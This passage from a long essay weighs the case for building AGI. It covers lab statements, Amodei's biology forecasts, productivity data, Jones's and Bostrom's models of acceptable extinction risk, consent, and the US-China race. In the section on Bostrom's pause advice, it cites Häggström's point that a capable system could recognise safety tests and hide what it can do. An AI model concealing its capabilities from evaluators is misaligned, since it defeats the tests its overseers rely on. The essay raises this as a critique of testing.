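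AlphaFold is also a specialised program. It learned to predict protein shapes from roughly 170,000 that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and it can't do anything else. So it is good evidence that AI can help biologists, but much weaker evidence that they need AGI. A supporter of AGI could reply that few scientific problems have so many solved examples, and that the others will need a more general system. AlphaFold's success doesn't establish this, though it may be true.

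### 2023: abundance and extinction

In December 2022, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, Altman wrote that he would "have to monetize it somehow at some point". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft expected OpenAI to more than repay its investment, and that OpenAI might start to behave more like a profit-seeking business. As a reason for building general AI, concrete benefits suited a company that needed revenue much better than the founders' fear of Google did. Hardly anyone will pay for a subscription because OpenAI is more careful than a competitor, but people may pay for help with a contract or a medical question.

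In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI said AGI could increase abundance, boost the world economy and help scientists discover new things. It also said it would act as if the risks were existential. OpenAI did not think stopping development forever was "possible or desirable", because the upside was so great.

OpenAI said the upside of AGI was so great that it did not believe stopping development forever was possible or desirable. The size of the upside affects whether stopping is desirable, but it doesn't obviously affect whether stopping is possible, except by making people more tempted to cheat. The conclusion is also easier to defend because it rejects only a permanent ban, not a delay. OpenAI itself expected that AGI developers would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

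The essay also argued that releasing products was a safety measure, because people and governments could learn from each of a series of gradually stronger systems while the stakes were low. The argument is reasonable, and ChatGPT did make legislators pay attention. But the same releases brought in money for larger models and pushed competitors to hurry. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that has no plans to stop pumping but promises to get everything right at some indefinite future time.

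In an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and answered, "That point is now." It also wrote that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

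The letter's signatories looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the benefits of the systems it already had. They disagreed with the laboratories about whether people needed the next model straight away. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign, and no laboratory announced a pause.

The heads of all three companies did sign a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published on 30 May. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They had publicly agreed that the technology they were building might kill everyone, which is extraordinary in any industry. But the statement gave no probability and requested no specific action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve new training runs. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted regulations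 that would burden smaller competitors. The signatures are about equally consistent with that motive and with sincere worry.

Altman said in *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 magazine profile, that when he was younger he had worried that people would create something that would colonise the universe and leave humans behind in the solar system. He now thought this was "so naive".

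The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, thought fears about AI were misguided. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

If AI leads to cures, delaying it means that people die while they wait. About 60 million people die each year, so if a treatment prevented one percent of those deaths, getting it a year sooner would save 600,000 people. But anyone who thinks haste makes a catastrophe more likely also has to count the deaths a catastrophe would cause, and Andreessen dismissed those by listing "existential risk" among the bad ideas he called enemies. He also treated AI as a single thing that people can only speed up or slow down, but the pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a laboratory could have followed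 it and kept working on AlphaFold.

Elon Musk signed the pause letter and registered xAI in the same month. When he announced the company in July 2023, its stated goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe". He said he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this wasn't realistic, the same argument Altman had made to him in 2015.

Curiosity had been Turing's reason too, but Turing thought people would learn about the mind from trying to build one, even if they failed. Musk expects the finished machine to make the discoveries, so xAI has to succeed in building one that is better at physics than physicists are. Musk also offered curiosity as a safety method, arguing that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But being interesting doesn't guarantee good treatment, since biologists find mice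 interesting and still run harmful experiments on them.

### More computers as the answer to inequality

The promises had grown by September 2024, when Altman published *The Intelligence Age*. Capital Brief quotes his prediction that "astounding triumphs", such as fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, would eventually become commonplace. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) points out that he admitted AI would disrupt jobs but didn't discuss the fear that a superintelligence might turn on its makers. He had signed the extinction statement sixteen months earlier. When the essay appeared, OpenAI was reportedly close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of about $150 billion, so he had a strong incentive to describe how valuable AI could become.

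In 2024 Altman still worried that AI might become "mostly a tool for rich people". His remedy in 2021 had been a tax on companies, but now it was to make computing power abundant, which would take a lot of energy and chips. If he was right, building too slowly would hurt the poor most. More computing power would make AI cheaper to use, but it would not replace the wages that Altman had expected people to lose.

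### Decades of biology in 5 to 10 years

Amodei made a much more careful case for the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He had mostly avoided the subject before, partly because AI companies that talk about benefits can sound like propagandists. He also thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while his company's actions could change the risks. By this reasoning, the prospect of cures isn't much of a reason for Anthropic to exist, even though it may be a reason for the world to want AI.

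He imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and directs laboratory equipment through a computer. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument about biology goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
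2. These discoveries depend mainly on ingenuity. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes.
3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once.
4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as often, and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

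The second step is the weakest, because people remember the ingenious projects that worked and have mostly forgotten the equally ingenious ones that failed. If luck or slow experiments decided which projects worked, more intelligence would help less than Amodei expects. He called the estimate a guess and was unusually open about what might limit it.

| Bottleneck | Example | Why Amodei still expects fast progress |
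| --- | --- | --- |
| The speed of the physical world | Cells take days to grow, and animal experiments take months | Laboratories can run many experiments at once |
| Poor data | Measurements often miss which cell a protein came from | AI could invent better instruments |
| Complexity | Human metabolism is very hard to change in a predictable way | Precise tools such as CRISPR get around some of it |
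| People and institutions | Clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy | Drugs that work very well win approval faster |

The first bottleneck, waiting for experiments, limits how much AI can speed up a project. If waiting takes up a share w of the project's time, and AI does everything else instantly, the project can go at most 1/w times as fast. If half the time is waiting, it can go twice as fast. To go ten times as fast, waiting can take up no more than a tenth of the time. In drug development it takes up far more than that, because human trials alone usually take years.

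Amodei gets around this limit by having AI run many projects at once. He therefore doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, but is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. But millions of copies of an AI biologist would still share the world's existing laboratories and trial volunteers. Amodei thinks AI might greatly reduce the experimental work each discovery takes. If it doesn't, ten times the discoveries will need roughly ten times the laboratories, and he doesn't estimate what those would cost or how long they would take to build.

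He argued that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a small effect. By his count, regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thought an excellent drug might take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccines are a favourable example, because in a pandemic thousands of volunteers soon catch the disease and researchers quickly learn whether a vaccine works. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait for healthy people to become ill, however good the drug is.

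If all went well, Amodei expected the end of most cancer, prevention of Alzheimer's, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He defended the lifespan figure by pointing out that life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century, but he conceded that this gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children, and that slowing ageing is a different problem. He also noted that researchers might double the lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

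He was less confident about growth, because people put more obstacles in its way. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, the region's income per person would rise from roughly $2,000 to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's is about $13,000, so reaching that level would take about ten years, the top of his range, and longer if the region's population keeps growing.

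The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions were tighter constraints than Amodei thought. Amodei did not claim that intelligence would remove them. He hoped that half of the health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and said this would take a huge effort by governments and charities. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, and proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead. He also thought AI would eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system would stop making sense, but he had no settled plan to replace it.

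### Discoveries and treatments by late 2026

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so it is too early to say that his prediction has failed. But there is already some evidence about where AI advances quickly and where it doesn't.

AI-driven research has moved fastest in mathematics. Amodei's definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and AI systems now do this regularly. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Such results support Amodei's view that more intelligence can produce discoveries faster. They don't test his view of what would slow discovery down, because mathematics needs no experiments on cells or patients and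 a computer can check the answer.

The company Profluent announced in April 2024 that it had used AI to design a new gene editor, OpenCRISPR-1, which edited DNA in human cells in the laboratory. Six months later, Amodei's essay listed better versions of CRISPR among the discoveries that AI might make. Turning a gene editor that works in laboratory cells into a treatment can take many years. Regulators first approved a CRISPR treatment in late 2023, about eleven years after scientists showed that CRISPR could edit DNA as they chose.

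Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal disease that scars the lungs, is much closer to reaching patients. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and short. Rentosertib has since entered a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval.

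Human trials of rentosertib began around the start of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and have already lasted more than four years. Amodei thought one year was possible for an excellent drug. Like AlphaFold, rentosertib supports the case for specialised AI, because it could help people with scarred lungs even if nobody ever built AGI.

### Investment and productivity

Growth is harder to check, because building AI raises measured output before anyone uses it. When a company builds a data centre in the United States, the construction counts towards gross domestic product (GDP) even if the computers inside prove useless. But Altman and Amodei promised that people would be able to produce far more with the same effort, which should appear as higher productivity, or output per hour of work.

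Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of AI investment from 2025 to 2032, in a paper he discusses in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. Relative to the economy, that is more than the United States spent on its railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

Even so, the effect on American output has been small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the data centre boom. Furman found that building and equipping data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the investment and the higher share prices had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman, an economist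 who advised President Obama, warns that these estimates come from one model.

Other economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Because that is an annual rate, it adds a little under 0.2 percent to output over one quarter, so the gap with Furman's figure is smaller than it looks.

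None of these figures measures what people have achieved by using AI. Furman thinks he sees early signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his estimates. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds a small effect so far. It attributes the recent improvement in American productivity mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and notes that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is more sceptical, and argues that the apparent technology boom disappears once economists adjust for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

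Altman wrote in 2021 that growth would be "extremely rapid" once AI started to arrive, but the national figures show no such growth. The gains could still come, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. About half of the effect that Furman found comes from higher share prices, which directly enrich only shareholders. Altman had proposed his fund to make every American adult a shareholder.

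## How much risk the promise of growth or cures would justify

If AI can deliver the growth and cures that its builders have promised, the world loses out on some of those benefits every year it goes without it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how large the loss from delay could be. People with very advanced technology could settle other stars, and he put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10^13. If each star supported 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people. He calculated that each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

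Bostrom argued against hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for just one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the future. So would a rise of one percentage point in the chance that humanity dies out before it begins using them. Someone who counts all possible future people equally should therefore be willing to wait ten million years to remove one percentage point of existential risk. Nobody could realistically delay AI for anything like that long, so on this view safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed.

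The conclusion is weaker for someone who holds what philosophers call a person-affecting view and cares only about people who already exist. Those people gain nothing if humanity reaches the stars after they have died. Bostrom saw that anyone with this view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, but in 2003 he didn't calculate which was greater.

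### How long to run a dangerous machine

In the simpler of the two models in Charles Jones's paper on growth and existential risk, society chooses how long to run an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. To weigh the added consumption against the risk of death, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. American estimates of the value of a life are around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

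Running the AI for one more year therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and gains 10 percent. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of their annual consumption. They should stop running the AI when that multiple reaches ten, because the cost then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never switch the AI on, because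 the cost starts at 12 percent. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up". Nobody can currently measure the risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, although that difference can determine whether people should run the AI for 40 years or never switch it on.

### A worked example

Jones's formula for the risk cutoff comes from his second model, in which people face all the risk at the moment they adopt AI. The cutoff is 1 − V₀/V₁, where V₀ is the value of life without AI and V₁ is its value with AI.

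This illustration simplifies his assumptions. People discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience, and 1 percent of them die each year, so each year counts about 2 percent less than the one before. Consumption, c, starts at 1 and grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it. Welfare in a given year is u, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption.

Suppose first that u = 6 + ln c, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With growth at rate g, ln c after t years is simply g × t. Adding up all future years gives

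V = 6/0.02 + g/0.02²

V₀ = 300 + 50 = 350

V₁ = 300 + 250 = 550

cutoff = 1 − 350/550 ≈ 36%

Now suppose that extra wealth matters less, with u = 7 − 1/c. Welfare still starts at 6, but it can never exceed 7 however rich people become. The sum is now

V = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

V₀ = 350 − 25 = 325

V₁ = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

cutoff = 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 5%

Finally, suppose that AI also halves mortality, to 0.5 percent a year. Future years with AI now lose only 1.5 percent of their value annually, so

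V₁ = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

cutoff = 1 − 325/458 ≈ 29%

Jones gets 35 percent, 4.9 percent and 29.0 percent in the corresponding cases. The first figure differs slightly because he uses a curve that is very close to the logarithm but not identical to it.

### Why cures justify more risk than wealth

The same arithmetic can show how much risk the promise of wealth and the promise of cures would each justify. Every row below uses u = 7 − 1/c and compares AI with a V₀ of 325.

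| What AI brings | V₁ | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Half the mortality, with no extra growth | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Half the mortality and growth of 10 percent | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Half the mortality and infinite consumption | 466.7 | 30.4% |

In Jones's model, infinite wealth justifies much less risk than halving the death rate does. People already get 6 of a possible 7 units of welfare each year, so more money can raise a year's welfare by at most a sixth, while an extra year of life adds 6 or 7 units. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones explains the difference by saying that cures and extinction are "in the same units", since cures prevent deaths and extinction causes them.

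If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, it has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and notes that much of the economics literature assumes the value of extra consumption falls faster than the logarithmic curve implies. If he is right, a company that promises only wealth can justify a risk of a few percent at most, far below the 10 to 25 percent that Dario Amodei has estimated. To justify a risk that large, the company would have to promise much longer lives.

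Anyone who justifies the risk by the promised cures also has to show that the cures require general AI. If specialised programs such as AlphaFold could halve mortality on their own, V₀ would rise from 325 to 438, general AI would add only the faster growth, and the cutoff would fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent.

### People who have not been born

The worked example counts only people alive now. Jones's model includes births, but only by subtracting the birth rate from the rate at which people discount the future. He assumes the difference is 1 percent, so his answers match the example's.

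He then gives the future more weight by lowering that difference to −0.45 percent. The cutoff for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as Bostrom's 2003 argument would suggest, because extinction now destroys more. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, partly because birth rates stay the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster forever. Jones checks this with a simpler case, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare would still accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

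This is compatible with Bostrom's view that safety is nearly all that matters once future people are counted, because he and Jones are answering different questions. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which would leave every future generation with short lives. Bostrom was considering a delay, after which future generations would still get long lives. Someone who cares about those generations could be right to accept a 50 percent risk if the only alternative is never adopting AI, but wrong to accept even a 2 percent risk if waiting a century would reduce it to 1 percent.

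### Waiting for a safer version

Jones also treats the risk as fixed in his formula. Amodei rejects this assumption because he thinks the risk depends on what the builders do. Jones concedes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and to use calculations like his once it can't.

Even a risk well under the cutoff may not be worth taking today if waiting would reduce it. In the case where AI halves mortality and the cutoff is 29 percent, if the risk today is 20 percent, building now is worth 0.8 × 458, or about 366, compared with 325 for never building. If five years of safety work would cut the risk to 10 percent, waiting is worth about 402. That includes about 29 for the five years of ordinary life and about 374 for the time afterwards, after allowing for the remaining risk, the people who die in the meantime and the delay. The five-year wait is better than building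 now if it brings the risk below about 18.7 percent.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added non-AI economic growth and a pause for safety work to Jones's model. Both additions weakened the case for accepting a high risk. Houlden later found an error that had made the code miss some of the best solutions, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases.

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in his 2026 paper, this time from the standpoint of people who already exist. His model justifies less waiting than the illustration above, because the people in it have less time left and far more to gain. On his figures, about 12 percent of the people alive today would die during a five-year wait and miss very large benefits. The wait would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from 20 percent to below about 10 percent.

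In his basic timing model, safety work reduces the risk by the same fraction every year. People should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost in that year. This means launching when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105 and P* is about 19 percent. Bostrom's waiting times for several starting risks are:

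| Annual reduction in risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

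The longest waits come when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. In Bostrom's variations, discounting future years by 3 percent lengthens the waits, sometimes to "never", while assuming that life after launch will be much better shortens them. In a version where people value extra centuries less than extra decades, a society that starts with a 50 percent chance that launching would kill everyone, and cuts that risk by 10 percent a year, should wait 8.4 years and launch when the risk is 20.6 percent.

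These answers depend heavily on leaving out future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the danger that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, would destroy humanity first. Suppose these other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year and a successful launch would remove them. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, humanity has the best chance of survival if it waits about 29 years, until the AI risk is about 1 percent. With the same starting risk and safety progress, Bostrom's model, which counts only people alive today, recommends waiting eight months. Binder still found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept a higher risk.

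### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In his scenarios, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the next year, after which progress slows. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause in one typical scenario is about 1.3 years. In that scenario, it would also be better to skip the five years and start the pause immediately, if people could choose to.

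The advice depends on that burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives from evidence. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from a weaker predecessor, but a more capable system may also be harder to study. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that safety tests are useless if a system is clever enough to recognise them and hide what it can do. When Bostrom adds tests to his model, he assumes that a system with an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, a run of good results could mislead the people deciding whether to launch.

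Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Readers took the analysis as a recommendation anyway. In his newsletter *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

Bostrom's paper appalled Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who credits Bostrom with shaping his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself an easy way to disown reckless conclusions by calling them the result of a calculation. He also objects that Bostrom measures how well existing people's lives go but mostly ignores what they want, although many of them want humanity to continue after they die.

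Critics made the same objection in the comments under the paper. One commenter replied that people's behaviour shows little concern for the distant future, and cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Bostrom answered that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without claiming it is the whole truth, as he had done in earlier papers on future generations.

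That defence of the method is fair, and a mild concern for future generations would not change his simplest result much either. His 97 percent cutoff would fall to 50 percent only if a person valued humanity's survival as much as about 1,320 extra years of their own life. But a mild concern could affect the timing much more, because future people lose almost nothing from a short delay.

### Paying to lower the risk

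People can also give up money for safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the risk is spread over the next two decades, it could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP every year, provided the spending works.

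For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His full model, which allows for doubts about how much safety money can buy, still justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is about $300 billion a year.

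This makes it harder to use a high cutoff as an excuse. Someone who says that cures would justify a 10 percent risk is placing a very high value on human life, which implies that they should also spend enormous sums to reduce the risk. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, similarly argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. It also argues that a democratic government can't base its policy on the interests of all future people, because that would justify extreme sacrifices by the people alive today. The 29-year wait in the example above might well be such a sacrifice for anyone over 60.

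### Who may accept the risk for others

In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, and only the patient dies if it fails. A company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of about eight billion people without asking them. Häggström prefers to compare the launch to a taxi driver who asks the passengers for permission to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström acknowledges that the benefits of AI could be vastly greater than five minutes, but the driver would still need the passengers' permission if the benefit were larger.

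Jones notes that the models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. By that reasoning, if a 29 percent cutoff is right, a government could justifiably kill a randomly chosen 28 percent of its citizens to double the lifespans of the rest. Hardly anyone would accept this, even though the average person would be slightly better off.

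People have good reasons to disagree about this gamble, which weakens the possible defence that it is fair because everyone would agree to it beforehand. Suppose that superintelligence would give everyone 20 more years. By Bostrom's simplest measure, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67 percent, since 1 − 10/30 is about 0.67. A person with 60 years left should accept no more than 25 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the first person should favour launching and the second should oppose it. Bostrom recognises this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. He suggests that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour speed. But that argument is about how a planner should add up people's interests, and it doesn't explain why anyone may act on the total without asking them.

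It is hard to say what asking people for consent would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse. If every person on Earth could veto superintelligence, nobody could ever build it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects in history. A majority vote would avoid this problem, but the people outvoted would not have consented in the medical sense. Häggström therefore asks for collective rather than individual consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he proposes that a "solid majority" of the world's population should agree first. No institution could hold such a vote today, and children, who have the most years to lose, presumably could not take part.

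People who die while the launch is delayed didn't consent to the delay either, and some of them would no doubt have chosen a dangerous launch over certain death. Häggström could answer that failing to save people is different from killing them. That answer is strong if the launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone else, but weak if the chance is one in a billion. An appeal to consent therefore still requires a cutoff for acceptable risk, though it changes who should set it.

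At present, individuals set their own limits on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Several companies release models every year, so a limit on the total risk would have to cover all their models.

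## 2017 to 2026: the race between the United States and China

Since 2017, American politicians and company founders have often argued for building advanced AI quickly because a limit on risk that bound every American company would not bind a Chinese one. They say that their country, or an alliance of democracies, must have general AI before a rival state does. OpenAI's founders had made much the same argument about Google, and governments had made it about Japan's computers in the 1980s.

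### China's plan and the American response

China's State Council released a national plan for AI on 20 July 2017. Its opening sentences include the aim of building "China's first-mover advantage", as translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The council said that the major developed countries already treated AI as a national strategy. It wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time.

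Rivalry was only one of the council's reasons. It also wanted AI to provide a new source of growth, help with an ageing population, and improve schools and medical care. It hoped AI would maintain social stability by detecting changes in how groups of people think and feel. It acknowledged risks to jobs and privacy and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Its targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 did not include a machine that matches people at most tasks.

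American fears of losing an AI race date from this plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to American intelligence officials and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". But in their emails that year, OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting work on facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

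The US National Security Commission on AI gave the argument official standing in 2021. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China. They also called it a competition of values, because China was using AI for surveillance and repression. They wanted the United States to make its own advanced chips, since most came from a single plant 110 miles from China. Like the State Council, they were mainly concerned with AI in general, as a tool for armies and industries. They welcomed racing alongside partners towards goals such as new vaccines.

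### Three essays from 2024

By 2024 the race was for superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the most forceful case for winning it that June in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. He expected billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He also argued that a dictator who built superintelligence first could police the population with perfectly obedient robots and might never lose power.

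The Gulf War shows what a large technological lead can do, but Aschenbrenner himself puts that lead at 20 to 30 years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. His argument depends on superintelligence turning a year or two of research into decades' worth of working weapons, which somebody would have to build and test. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Nobody can rule out Aschenbrenner's scenario, but he treats it as close to certain.

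He also presented racing as a safety measure. He argued that developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they could control their systems, which a country could do with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He dismissed a safety treaty as "fanciful" because either side could break it and reach superintelligence before the other reacted.

In the Washington Post on 25 July 2024, Altman asked whether the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power. He wrote that "there is no third option", as quoted by Ma (2024) in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*. He wanted better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions. According to Axios' *Altman urges U.S.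 action to beat China in AI race* (2024), his suggested models for those institutions included the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors work in rival countries, so a similar one for AI would be something like a third option.

In 2015 Altman worried about one company controlling general AI. By 2024 he wanted to keep foreign governments from controlling it, and he was asking for public help for an industry in which his own company was a leader.

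Dario Amodei made his proposal that October, in the same essay where he predicted a century of progress in biology. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, restrict its rivals' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer to share the economic benefits with countries that stopped opposing it. Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept, until the holdouts found it better to join too. Holdouts would be choosing under the threat of a superior military, so the plan falls short of the charter's promise to benefit everyone.

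### Chips and DeepSeek

The race argument justifies export controls if the best AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, the United States and its allies control the means of making them, and China can't quickly replace them. The Biden administration accepted all three claims and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Transformer finds that officials acted partly because they believed in AGI and expected the first country to reach it to gain a permanent advantage.

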